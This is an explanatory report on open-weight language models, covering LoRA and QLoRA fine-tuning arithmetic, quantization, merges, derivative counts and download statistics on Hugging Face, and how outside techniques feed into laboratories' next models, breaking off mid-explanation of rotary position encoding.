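# Community Fine-Tuning and Developer Feedback in the Development of Open-Weight Language Models

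## What is an open-weight model, and how can one person modify it?

An open-weight model is a language model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, whether or not its data and code are public. Some of the best-known families are Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi, Meta's Llama and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. With Anthropic's Claude and most of OpenAI's GPT models, a customer instead sends text to a server and gets text back, without downloading the model. Some open-weight models are very large. In October 2026 the French company Mistral posted the weights of its trillion-parameter Mistral Large 4 on Hugging Face, the main public platform for such files (Stanciuc, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026).

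Anyone who has the weights can change them and publish the result. The model a laboratory trained and released is the original model, and a published model that someone makes from its weights is a derivative. Qwen alone has more than 170,000 derivatives, according to a Hugging Face count that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026).

Some companies that release weights expect to gain from what outsiders do with them. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained the release of Llama by saying that the more people use it, "the more the flywheel will spin for making Llama better" (quoted in Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, 2025). Meta has an interest in the claim that wider use improves the model. Whether the claim is true depends partly on how much an outsider with the weights and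 one computer can change.

### Weights and the two stages of training

A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text a few characters long. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it and runs the computation again. Most of that computation is multiplying lists of numbers by large tables of numbers, called matrices, whose entries are the model's weights. A model with 8 billion parameters has about 8 billion weights. Each weight usually takes 16 bits (two bytes), so the file is about 16 GB.

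Training sets a model's weights automatically. It starts with random values and adjusts them a little at a time so that the model gives higher probability to the text in its training data. In pre-training, the first and by far the most expensive stage, a laboratory trains the model on an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which continues a passage fluently but may respond to a question with more questions instead of an answer. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Linåker and colleagues list the usual techniques: supervised training on pairs of instructions and good responses, reinforcement learning from human preferences between answers, and safety training to reduce harmful output.

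An outsider who fine-tunes a released model is, mathematically, doing more post-training. If the original weights are Φ, fine-tuning looks for a change ΔΦ that maximizes the total log-probability that the model with weights Φ + ΔΦ gives to the desired responses in a new data set. The laboratory's own supervised post-training follows the same formula, but the outsider has less data and money and starts from the laboratory's finished weights. Almost no outsiders can afford pre-training, so they work on the last and cheapest part of the process.

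### Open weights and open source

People often call all downloadable models open source, a habit that the Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) complains about. The Initiative maintains the standard definition of open-source software, and in October 2024 it issued a definition for AI. Under that definition, anyone must be free to use a system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it, with or without changes. To allow this, the developer must publish the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. An open-weight release need only include the parameters.

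Few prominent models meet the definition. In the trials described in the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, volunteers found that Pythia, OLMo and T5, all built for research, met it, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral did not. Little had changed by 2026, when Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* compared sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the data recipe the definition requires. Some developers go partway. NVIDIA publishes much but not all of the data behind its Nemotron models, as Nathan Lambert, who helped build OLMo, pointed out in a Harvard lecture, *Open Language Models* (2026).

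Some critics find the definition too lax. The security writer Bruce Schneier argued in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"* that training data is the source code of a neural network, so a definition that lets developers keep data secret makes no sense. The Open Source Initiative replied that the law forbids sharing some data, such as medical records, and that people who modify a trained model do not necessarily work from its training data.

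The Open Source Initiative is right on that second point, at least for the kind of modification most common on Hugging Face. A person who wants Qwen to write better Portuguese needs the weights, some Portuguese text and free training software. The missing data matters more for diagnosis. If the model repeats a false claim, an outsider can train it to stop, but cannot find the documents the claim came from or repeat the pre-training without them. The Initiative concludes that open weights limit outside contributions to "superficial fine-tuning rather than in-depth improvements". "Superficial" seems too harsh, given how much fine-tuning can change, but outsiders can only repair their own copies, and the laboratory has to correct any fault in the pre-training data.

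What a person may do with a model also depends on its license. DeepSeek uses the MIT license, and Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss use Apache 2.0. Both licenses let anyone modify, sell and redistribute the weights, provided they keep a notice. Other companies write their own terms, and Lambert lists several. Kimi K3's license requires hosting businesses with more than $20 million in revenue to make a separate agreement. Llama 4's license requires people who publish derivatives to put "Llama" in the name. Courts have tested few of these license terms.

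### What people do to a downloaded model

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks. For example, *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026) trained one of Mistral's small general-purpose models to describe a protein's function from its sequence. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests, deliberately or by accident.

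A person can fine-tune a model without changing its original weights by training an adapter, a small set of added weights that changes the model's behavior. In *QLoRA*, Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) released 32 fine-tuned versions of Meta's first LLaMA models as adapters. A user who already had the matching LLaMA model needed only the adapter, which could be as small as 26 MB for the smallest model.

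Quantization means storing a model's weights with fewer bits so that it needs less memory. The weights usually go from 32 or 16 bits down to 8, 4, 3 or 2 (*Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods for Portuguese Question Answering*, 2026). The simplest 8-bit method divides each weight by the largest absolute value in its group, multiplies by 127 and rounds. For example, a weight of 0.30 in a group whose largest value is 0.50 becomes 76.2, so the file stores 76, along with one scale factor for the whole group. Reversing the steps gives 0.2992. Each weight loses a little accuracy, and the model takes half the space it did at 16 bits.

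A merge combines the weights of two or more models without further training. Suppose one person has fine-tuned a model on mathematics and another has fine-tuned the same model on German. The two files have the same layout, so a short script can average them entry by entry. If an entry is 0.20 in one file and 0.30 in the other, it is 0.25 in the merge. The merged model may be good at both tasks or worse than either parent. People find out by trying, and merging appeals to them because each attempt takes very little computation.

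Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another. Unlike the other methods, it does not require the weights of the model that produces those outputs. An early example is Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with answers that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 generated, which researchers used to tune LLaMA. *Accurate LoRA-Finetuning Quantization of LLMs via Information Retention* (2024) still used Alpaca as a standard data set. GPT-3.5 was closed, but the researchers needed only its text. The tuned model was derived from LLaMA and shared no weights with GPT-3.5.

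### How low-rank adaptation works

Full fine-tuning produces a change ΔΦ as large as the model itself, so every new task requires another complete copy, and the training run has to keep track of every weight. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), a paper from a team at Microsoft, introduced low-rank adaptation, which avoids these problems and became the most common kind of adapter. The method started from a guess that the change fine-tuning makes to a weight matrix is simple, even when the matrix is huge.

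"Simple" has an exact meaning. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns can have any rank up to 4,096. If the change has a low rank r, then it equals the product of two thin matrices, B with r columns and A with r rows. The modified matrix W′ is therefore

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

where W is the original matrix and α is a constant that the person training the adapter chooses. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r = 16, training goes like this:

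1. Freeze W. The computation uses it throughout but never alters it.
2. Fill A (16 × 4,096) with random numbers and B (4,096 × 16) with zeros. BA is then zero, so the modified model starts out identical to the original.
3. Feed in a training example. When it reaches this matrix it is a list x of 4,096 numbers, and it takes two routes. On one, W multiplies it. On the other, A reduces it to 16 numbers and B expands those back to 4,096. Scale the second result by α/r and add it to the first.
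4. Compare the model's predictions with the desired text, work out how the error depends on each entry of A and B, and shift those entries slightly to reduce it. Go on to the next example.
5. At the end, save A and B as a small file, or add (α/r)BA to W once and save the complete matrix.

With α = 32 and r = 16, the factor α/r is 2. Dividing by r reduces the need to retune other settings when someone tries a different rank.

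W has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 entries. A and B have 16 × 4,096 each, or 131,072 together, which is 0.78% of the number in W. This percentage falls as the matrix gets wider, because W grows with the square of the width and the adapter grows only in proportion to it.

Hu and colleagues tested the guess on GPT-3, whose matrices have ranks as high as 12,288, and found that a rank of one or two could be enough. With rank 4 on two kinds of matrix in each layer, the file saved for each customized version shrank from 350 GB to 35 MB. A hundred versions would need about 354 GB of storage, including the original model, instead of 35 TB. Because the adapter is added into W, the finished model runs exactly as fast as before, unlike models with earlier adapter designs. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, the method did as well as full fine-tuning or slightly better, averaging 87.2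 against 86.4 for a small model called RoBERTa-base and 91.3 against 91.1 for a model twelve times its size.

Later work qualified this. Dettmers and colleagues matched full fine-tuning on large models only when they put adapters on every linear layer, rather than just on the two customary kinds of matrix. Once they did, the choice of rank made no difference. In September 2025 John Schulman and others returned to the question in "LoRA Without Regret", an article on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the American AI company Thinking Machines. The commentator Kellogg (2025), writing in *ThinkyMachines*, summarized its finding as LoRA equals full fine-tuning as long as the data set is small and LoRA isn't used for pre-training. Most people who modify models at home meet both conditions.

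### Why memory was the obstacle

Running a model requires enough memory to hold its weights, and training it requires several times more. Engineers still use the accounting in *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019). Adam, the most common training algorithm, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the recent gradients (the directions in which the error falls) and one of their squares. In the usual mix of precisions, each weight takes 2 bytes for itself, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise master copy and 4 for each of the two averages, for a total of 16 bytes. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs 128 GB, plus memory for the intermediate results of the computation. Storing the averages at lower precision reduces the count to 10 bytes per weight in *M+Adam* (2026), excluding the working copy. That is 80 GB for the same model, which is still more than any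 consumer graphics card can hold.

LoRA avoids most of this memory use because frozen weights need no gradients, master copies or averages. The frozen weights take 2 bytes each, so the 8-billion-weight model needs 16 GB. An adapter with 0.2% as many weights as the model, a common size, adds 16 million trainable weights and about a quarter of a gigabyte. In Hu and colleagues' GPT-3 experiment, LoRA cut training memory from 1.2 TB to 350 GB. Almost all of that 350 GB held the frozen model's 175 billion weights, at 2 bytes each.

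QLoRA, introduced by Dettmers and colleagues in May 2023, shrinks that remainder by storing the frozen weights in 4 bits and converting each matrix back to 16 bits only when multiplying. The adapter stays at 16 bits. Four bits can represent only 16 different values. Trained weights usually follow a bell curve around zero, so QLoRA spaces those values closer together near zero than at the ends. It also divides the weights into blocks of 64, each with its own scale factor, so that an unusually large weight reduces the precision of only the 63 others in its block. The scale factors would add half a bit per weight, but quantizing them too reduces that to 0.127 bits.

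For the 8-billion model the 4-bit weights come to 4 GB, with another 0.13 GB of scale factors. Real use runs higher. In the authors' own measurement a 7-billion model took 5,048 MB where bare arithmetic gives 3,500, so 6 GB is a safer estimate for 8 billion. The same arithmetic for three sizes of model, leaving out adapters and intermediate results, looks like this:

| Method | Bytes per original weight | 8 billion | 27 billion | 1 trillion |
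|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning with Adam | 16 | 128 GB | 432 GB | 16,000 GB |
| LoRA on 16-bit weights | 2 | 16 GB | 54 GB | 2,000 GB |
| QLoRA on 4-bit weights | 0.5 | 4 GB | 13.5 GB | 500 GB |

Dettmers and colleagues used the method to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model in 24 hours on a single card with 48 GB of memory, a job that would otherwise have taken more than 780 GB. They reported that the resulting chatbot, Guanaco, reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's performance on a set of test questions. That figure deserves some suspicion, since GPT-4 graded the answers and they themselves warned that chatbot benchmarks were not trustworthy. More important for individuals, they found that a data set of 9,000 conversations produced a better chatbot than a 450,000-example sample of a much larger collection, and a small group of volunteers could produce 9,000 good examples.

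### Tools, hardware and cost in 2026

Both methods are now routine. A developer in 2026 typically writes a short script using free libraries from Hugging Face. Transformers loads the model, PEFT attaches the adapter, and TRL runs the training. The protein researchers used Transformers and PEFT, and said a single commodity GPU could fine-tune a model of several billion parameters. The table suggests how large a model one GPU can handle. Qwen3.8-27B, which Alibaba released in August 2026, takes up 13.5 GB in 4-bit form, which leaves some room on a 24 GB gaming card. Mistral Large 4 would need eleven 48 GB cards just to hold its 4-bit weights.

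People who want to modify the largest models therefore rent computing power. Thinking Machines sells a service called Tinker, which trains LoRA adapters on the company's machines while the customer supplies the data and controls the training procedure. According to Hugging Face (2026), all the models Tinker offers are open-weight.

A modest fine-tuning job takes little computing time. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token: two to make the prediction, two to pass the error back through the layers and two to work out how each weight should change. LoRA skips nearly all of the last two, which is why it needs only about 67% of the computation of full fine-tuning, a figure that Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide for TRL users, takes from Schulman's article. For example, training an 8-billion-weight model on 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each takes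 four operations per weight over 5 million tokens, or 1.6 × 10¹⁷ operations. A card that sustains 50 trillion operations a second finishes one pass in about 53 minutes, or somewhat longer with 4-bit weights because of the conversions. The developer pays for about an hour's rent of one card, or just for the electricity if they already own one.

Failed attempts, data preparation, testing and hosting the model can all cost more than that hour. In the survey of 1,411 developers that Mozilla published, the most common challenge was high infrastructure or compute costs, named by 27%, while 18% named difficulty with fine-tuning or customization. Fine-tuning is cheap, but it takes skill, and running a product built on the result costs extra.

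### What a page on the Hub contains

Most of this work ends up on the Hugging Face Hub, which had over three million public models at the start of December 2026, according to 凤凰网. Each model has its own page. One tab lists the weights (often split into files of a few gigabytes), a short configuration file that describes the architecture, and the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. Another shows the model card, in which the publisher explains what the model is for, how it was trained and how it scored. The page also shows the license and the number of recent downloads. Some publishers gate their models, so users must request access or accept terms before downloading.

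The base-model tag is the most useful entry for derivatives. The publisher uses it to name the model that the new one came from, and can label the new model as a fine-tune, an adapter, a quantization or a merge. The Hub links the two pages, so a reader can trace a model's lineage, the chain of models it descends from, back to the original. A third tab holds discussions, where any registered user can ask a question, report a problem or propose a change to the files.

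*The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* (Choksi, Mandel and Benthall, 2025) calls the Hub the primary place where community activity attaches directly to particular models. But publishers fill in the card and the tags themselves, and many leave them blank. An earlier analysis that Choksi and colleagues cite found that 31% of models specified a license and 14% declared their training data. Of the 1.1 million models in their own data, which ran to December 2024, only 8.5% had any comments or proposed changes.

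In a feedback loop, what happens after one release changes a later one. A laboratory posts an original model. Volunteers quantize it so that it runs on ordinary computers, and others fine-tune it for a language or a trade and publish the results. Developers build products on the original and the derivatives, and report the faults they find in GitHub issues and Hub discussions, and on Discord, Slack, Reddit and mailing lists, the channels that Linåker and colleagues describe. The laboratory's staff can read these reports, and can also see which derivatives people download and which techniques worked. Choksi and colleagues observe that a model's developers rarely update it after release, so most of what the staff learn can only go into the next model, whose release starts the process again. Any of these steps can fail. Most derivatives attract no comment, a laboratory cannot see what people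 do with its model on their own machines, and the next model may be better for reasons unrelated to anyone outside the laboratory.

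## How many modified models are there, and who uses them?

Nobody has a complete count of derivatives, because many publishers leave the base-model tag blank. The best figures are for Alibaba's Qwen family. Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives in its March 2026 report, 151,448 in its summer report, and more than 170,000 in its November 30 report. The latest count is about one in eighteen of the public models on the Hub. Most derivatives have almost no users, and the ones people download are often compressed copies of a well-known model.

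### Why the counts for Qwen differ

Constellation Research, a technology analyst firm, quoted the main figures from the summer report. Google's models came second with 82,506 derivatives. Qwen had 2.6 times as many derivatives as Meta and 4.7 times as many as Llama alone, which puts Meta at about 58,000 and Llama at about 32,000. Through the first seven months of 2026, 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives appeared each day. At that rate, the increase of about 38,000 between the March and summer counts would have taken six or seven months, but the two reports came out five months apart, so the March count probably reflects the Hub around the turn of the year. The November figure fits the same pace, since four more months would bring the total to between 173,000 and 177,000.

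Growth explains the differences among those three numbers, but other counts use different rules. In March, Hugging Face also counted more than 200,000 models that tag Qwen. This wider count can include derivatives whose publishers left the base-model entry blank, as well as models that are related to Qwen in some other way. In August, Alibaba put the number of derivatives at more than 300,000 in an emailed statement, Fortune (2026) reported. That was twice Hugging Face's count from the same week. Alibaba may have included other platforms, such as ModelScope, the Chinese model-sharing site it runs, but it also has an interest in reporting a large number. Hugging Face's count is safer to use because outsiders can check it against the public tags.

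| Published | Who counted | What they counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Hugging Face | Qwen derivatives | over 113,000 |
| March 2026 | Hugging Face | All models tagged Qwen | over 200,000 |
| August 2026 | Hugging Face | Qwen derivatives | 151,448 |
| August 2026 | Alibaba | Derivatives, by its own count | over 300,000 |
| November 2026 | Hugging Face | Qwen derivatives | over 170,000 |

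Even a strict count of derivatives exceeds the number of times someone fine-tuned a model, because it includes quantized copies. If one person fine-tunes Qwen for legal work and three others quantize the result, the Hub gains four derivatives from one fine-tune. The third-largest source of derivatives, after Qwen and Google, is Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantized copies and copies prepared for fine-tuning. Many of Unsloth's models are themselves versions of Qwen. Someone who fine-tunes one of these may list Unsloth's copy as the parent, and the new model then counts as a Qwen derivative only if the person counting traces its lineage back another step.

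### A narrower count

Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tried to limit the count to derivatives that matter for the development of language models. They began with a list of about 1,500 prominent models released since ChatGPT that take in and produce text. The list excludes image generators and embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that software can search by meaning. A model counted as a derivative if its base-model tag named a model on the list and it had more than five lifetime downloads. They also excluded copies in GGUF and MLX, two file formats for running models on one's own computer. GGUF is the usual format for quantized models, and MLX is for Apple's chips.

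That last exclusion removes a large and fast-growing group. The number of repositories that declare the GGUF format grew by 464% in the first seven months of 2026, while model repositories as a whole grew by 21.5%, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an account of Hugging Face's summer report by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Few of the ten leading model families offer official GGUF files, so volunteers make most of them. People download Qwen models in this format about 39.6 million times a month, nearly twice as often as Google's Gemma and more than five times as often as Llama. By the end of July, the Hub had a GGUF version of Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model released that month.

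Leaving these files out makes sense if the goal is to count the people changing what a model does. Converting Qwen to GGUF makes it easier to run but involves no further training.

Lambert and Brand report each family's share of new derivatives each month. Mistral led at first, peaking at 57% in December 2023. Meta's share rose from 25% in November 2023 to 44% in August 2024, then fell to 11% by February 2026. Qwen's share rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. They consider the release of Qwen2.5 in September 2024 the turning point.

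The date when Qwen took the lead is uncertain. Lambert and Brand write that it became the most common choice in June 2024, but they attribute that month's spike mostly to spam that got past the five-download filter. They also report that Meta led in the second half of 2024, so Qwen's lasting lead probably began around the end of that year. The 69% figure covers only the month when Alibaba released Qwen3.5. For May 2025 to March 2026, they describe Qwen's share only roughly, as 40% or more and growing slowly, with Meta and Google at about 10% each.

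Qwen's range of sizes probably accounts for much of this. Alibaba has released more than 460 open models, many of them small enough to fine-tune on one graphics card. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters were downloaded 32.9 million times, slightly more than all the models of MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Zhipu combined (32.8 million). theCUBE Research, another analyst firm, argues that a family like this can become a standard because developers can move from a small local model to a large hosted one within the same family.

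DeepSeek's models are popular, but few developers modify them. Chinese companies' models accounted for 70% of new derivatives in February 2026, and Qwen alone accounted for 69%, which left about one percentage point for DeepSeek and all the other Chinese companies. But in January, DeepSeek's models processed 31.1% of the open-model tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to hosted models. DeepSeek's main models have hundreds of billions of parameters, too many for most developers to fine-tune.

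DeepSeek has nevertheless published some very popular derivatives of its own. It made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B by distilling R1, its large reasoning model, into a Qwen model. By May 2026 this derivative had 24.7 million downloads on the Hub, compared with 24.8 million for R1 itself.

### Comparing a model with others of its size

Small models get far more downloads than large ones, partly because they cost less to run and partly because programmers load them in automated tests. Raw totals therefore say little about whether a particular release did well. Lambert and Brand's answer is the Relative Adoption Metric, or RAM:

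RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t)

Here D(m, t) is the number of downloads that model m has had t days after its release. C₁₀(b, t) is the number that the tenth-ranked model in the same size class b had at the same age. They calculate it at seven ages, from 7 days to 365. For Qwen3.5-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, the calculation at 30 days goes like this:

1. Put the model in its size class, which is 1 to 5 billion parameters.
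2. Take about twenty of the most downloaded models in that class and look up how many downloads each had 30 days after its own release.
3. Rank them and take the tenth. Its total is about 500,000.
4. Divide. Qwen3.5-4B had 2.4 million downloads after 30 days, so its score is 2.4 million / 500,000 = 4.8.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had only slightly more downloads at the same age, 2.7 million, but it scored 13.1 because the tenth-ranked model with 100 to 250 billion parameters had only about 206,000. By this measure, it was by far the more unusual success of the two. Lambert and Brand use the tenth-ranked model instead of the average because a single very popular small model can raise the average to about ten times the median.

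The metric may overrate new models because the comparison groups include old releases such as Llama 2 and Mixtral, which came out when the Hub had much less traffic. Downloads of the tracked models grew sixfold in the year to March 2026, so a recent model may beat the tenth-place mark partly because more people and programs are downloading. All the Qwen3.5 models in the report scored above 4, but traffic growth cannot fully explain their scores, since GLM 4.7 and DeepSeek V3.2 are also recent and stayed below 1.

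### Who publishes the models people download

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, had access to Hugging Face's internal download records from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted no more than one download of a model per user per day, and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. That left 851,000 of the Hub's 1.88 million models, which accounted for 97.6% of downloads. They then worked out what share went to models from each kind of publisher:

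| Publisher | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 16.5% | 34.0% | 39.6% | 38.7% |
| Companies | 69.2% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 37.0% |
| Community groups | 0.0% | 7.9% | 3.8% | 9.6% |
| Universities | 9.6% | 9.1% | 8.5% | 9.2% |
| Non-profits | 4.7% | 4.1% | 6.4% | 5.4% |

In March 2026 Hugging Face cited the rise in individuals' share of downloads from 17% to 39% as a sign of how much independent developers now matter. This is weaker evidence about language models than it looks, because the study covers every kind of model, and text generators received only about a fifth of downloads in 2025. Most of the rise had happened by 2023, after the image generator Stable Diffusion was released and thousands of people began publishing artistic styles for it as adapters. Individuals' share has been flat since 2024. The table also credits downloads to whoever uploaded the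 file, so a volunteer who quantizes a company's model gets credit for every download of that copy.

Longpre and colleagues call the people who convert and repackage models an intermediary layer. Three accounts, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, accounted for more than 22% of the downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025. A laboratory usually posts its weights in a format meant for data centers. The lmstudio-community account converts them to GGUF at several levels of compression for the desktop program LM Studio. Users can then pick the largest version that fits in their computer's memory. The mlx-community account converts weights to run on Apple's chips, and comfy repackages image and video models for the program ComfyUI.

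Compression has also become the most common modification among downloaded models. Quantized models rose from 1.1% of downloads in 2023 to 12.2% in 2025. Over the same period, models made with adapters and similar methods rose from 6.1% to 8.8%, and merges fell from 3.8% to 1.3%. Longpre and colleagues compare the intermediaries to cloud providers, which seems about right. The intermediaries decide which new models an ordinary user can run, and how soon, but they mostly leave the models' abilities unchanged.

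How analysts credit these copies can greatly change the results. Longpre and colleagues attributed 17.1% of downloads of recent models to Chinese developers, while Hugging Face's March report attributed 41% to Chinese models. The two periods overlap only partly, but another likely reason for the difference is that the first figure credits a quantized DeepSeek model from lmstudio-community to an international online group. Longpre and colleagues consider it equally valid to credit the maker of the base model, and do so in some other analyses.

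Less is known about who downloads these models. The Hub had 13 million registered users in 2025, and over 30% of Fortune 500 companies have verified accounts, though an account does not prove much use. Researchers use open-weight models heavily. At the latest NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, three leading AI conferences, papers that used only open-weight models were three times as common as papers that used only closed ones, according to 凤凰网.

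AI agents account for a growing share of activity on the Hugging Face Hub. In September 2026, clients that identify themselves as AI agents created about one in seven new repositories, counting data sets and applications as well as models. According to 华尔街见闻, Anthropic's Claude Code accounted for 44.4% of agent traffic in July and OpenAI's Codex for 20.8%. Nearly a quarter came from tools that Hugging Face could not identify. If agents keep publishing at this rate, the number of new derivatives will become a less reliable measure of how many people are working on a model.

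### Most repositories have hardly any downloads

According to Hugging Face's summer figures, 1.5% of model repositories, or about 44,000 of roughly 2.96 million, account for 99.2% of all downloads. 85.6% of repositories have had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime. If Qwen's derivatives follow the same pattern, only about 22,000 of the 151,448 had reached 200 downloads. This rough estimate is probably closer than the total to what most people would mean by models in use.

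Longpre and colleagues attributed 49.6% of downloads to the 2,875 models that ranked in the top 200 in at least one week over five years. Hugging Face appears to have repeated this figure in March, but applied it to only the 200 most downloaded models.

The other, harder problem is that the number of models with at least 200 downloads appears to have fallen. Longpre and colleagues found 851,000 in 2025, but the summer 2026 figures imply only about 426,000, even though the Hub had grown by more than half. Lifetime totals should not shrink, so either the two counts follow different rules or a great many models have disappeared from the Hub. In both counts, a small minority of models accounts for almost all downloads, but the exact percentages are less reliable than their decimal places suggest.

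### American releases built on Chinese models

Laboratories and chip companies publish derivatives too. In the first seven months of 2026, most of the open models with more than 100 billion parameters released in the United States were fine-tunes, quantizations, format conversions or hardware adaptations of Chinese models. The few original American models of that size were mainly Thinking Machines' Inkling, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 series and Arcee AI's Trinity-Large. In five of the seven months, the largest original American release had fewer than 130 billion parameters, while the largest Chinese one had at least 754 billion in all seven.

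NVIDIA and AMD published the most new model repositories of any companies in 2026, over 200 each, and Hugging Face noted that many of these models are tuned to show off the companies' own chips. AMD uploaded a large number of converted giant models and no original base model of that size. A chip company that converts Kimi or DeepSeek is doing roughly what lmstudio-community does, for customers with bigger machines. These releases show that Americans who want to run very large open-weight models mostly get them from Chinese laboratories. They are weaker evidence that American laboratories build their own research on Chinese models, so the headline in 华尔街见闻 accusing American open models of copying China's homework is unfair to much of this work.

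Permissive licenses make Chinese models easier to choose. Of the 178 Chinese models above 20 billion parameters released in 2026, 81% used Apache 2.0 or MIT licenses, compared with 29% of American models in the same size range.

### What a download measures

Most of the evidence about use depends on Hugging Face's download counts, which measure file requests rather than individual users. As Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains, the Hub adds one download each time a computer requests a particular file from a model's page, usually the short configuration file. It counts both GET requests, which fetch the file, and HEAD requests, which only ask for information about it, so a program can add to the total without downloading any weights. For GGUF models the Hub counts every weight file, so someone who copies a whole repository with eight compressed versions adds eight downloads, although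 most people take only one. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, the figures that publishers receive also count repeat downloads by the same user.

Automated requests can far outnumber other downloads. The automatic tests for vLLM, a program for running language models, download OPT-125M, a small, old model that hardly anyone otherwise uses. Longpre and colleagues found so many automated downloads that they excluded downloads made more than a year after a model's creation from many of their analyses. Hugging Face's summer figures show the same effect. Of the 25 most downloaded models in 2026, 13 dated from 2022 and none from 2026. The small embedding model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 was downloaded 1.55 billion times in seven months but had only 5,156 likes. Only one model was in the top 25 by both downloads and likes.

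Download counts barely reflect other kinds of use. A company can download a model once and use it to answer millions of requests from its own servers. Cloud services keep copies for their customers, and many Chinese developers get their models from ModelScope. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash came out in December 2025 and had 27.2% of the open-model tokens on OpenRouter by January, but its downloads did not rise comparably.

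Lambert and Brand acknowledge these limits but maintain that all the available usage data agree closely with downloads. Usage and downloads do both show the broad shift from American to Chinese models, but they agree poorly for single companies. Meta was still second in total downloads in March 2026, while its recorded share on OpenRouter had fallen from 37.4% to zero by August 2025. The zero may mean only that Llama dropped out of the top ten, since OpenRouter supplied figures for just the ten most used open models each month. Longpre and colleagues also distrust OpenRouter's figures, which they think favor models that developers cannot easily reach through another service.

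Trends over time are also hard to measure. Lambert and Brand removed abnormal spikes from their data up to July 2025, but not from the data they collected afterwards, so some of the growth since then may consist of spikes. In their data, DeepSeek V3.2 had 648,000 downloads 90 days after its release and 16 million in a snapshot from May 23, 2026. The jump could have come from a late rush of new users or from a few badly configured servers.

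Hugging Face's lifetime download totals can also fall. In June 2026, a developer who recorded them daily reported drops for several models in a post on the company's forum, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*. Between June 8 and June 13, Qwen3.5-4B went from 19.7 million downloads to 18.0 million, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 10.4% of its total. An employee replied that this was a known issue and that the team was working on it. Anyone estimating daily downloads by subtracting one day's total from the next would have got a negative number whenever the total fell.

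A laboratory can get somewhat better figures for its own models, because Hugging Face sells publishers anonymized logs of individual requests and counts of unique downloaders.

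## How do techniques invented outside the laboratories reach their next models?

In open-source software, someone who fixes a bug can send the changed code to the project's maintainers, who review it, test it and merge it into the next version. Laboratories use outsiders' methods, data and tools to train new models, but they almost never merge outsiders' modified weights.

A fine-tune or an adapter works only with the weights its maker started from. Laboratories usually train a new generation from random values, often with more or wider layers, so an old adapter may not fit. Even if it fits, it won't work, because two separately trained models store the same ability in different weights. A laboratory could merge a volunteer's fine-tune into its current model, but nobody can read a weight change the way a maintainer reads code, so its staff would have to test the result for lost abilities,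 weaker refusals and hidden backdoors. Getting the training data and repeating the fine-tuning is usually safer.

*国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (People's Daily, 2026) gives the example of SEA-LION v4, a model for Southeast Asian languages that a Singaporean program built on Qwen. To improve its next Qwen model in those languages, Alibaba would have more use for the program's texts and training recipe than for SEA-LION's weights.

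Model pages also attract few people who stay to improve one model together, as programmers do with software. Linåker and colleagues report that visitors mostly ask for documentation, help or access, and move on to newer models soon after a release.

Methods spread more easily, since a formula or a few lines of code can work on any model with a similar design. Technical reports and configuration files sometimes name the methods a laboratory used, so readers can trace a few of them from the first post to a finished model.

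### Longer context

A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can work with at once. For Meta's first LLaMA models it was 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 English words. People who ran these models at home wanted to give them longer documents, and the obstacle was the way the models represent word order.

To work out which earlier tokens matter for the current one, an attention layer turns every token into two lists of numbers, a query and a key, and multiplies the query of one token by the keys of the others. Rotary position encoding, or RoPE, adds the order of the tokens by rotation. It groups the d numbers in each list into pairs and treats each pair as a point on a plane. For a token at position m, it turns pair number i by the angle

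m·θᵢ, where θᵢ = b^(−2i/d)

In LLaMA, d is 128 and the base b is 10,000. The product of a query at position m and a key at position n depends on their positions only through the distance m − n.

The 64 pairs turn at different speeds, from one full turn every 6.3 tokens to one every 54,400. The slowest pair turns only about 14 degrees within 2,048 tokens. By token 8,000 it has turned 53 degrees, an angle that never occurred in training, and the model's output becomes incoherent.

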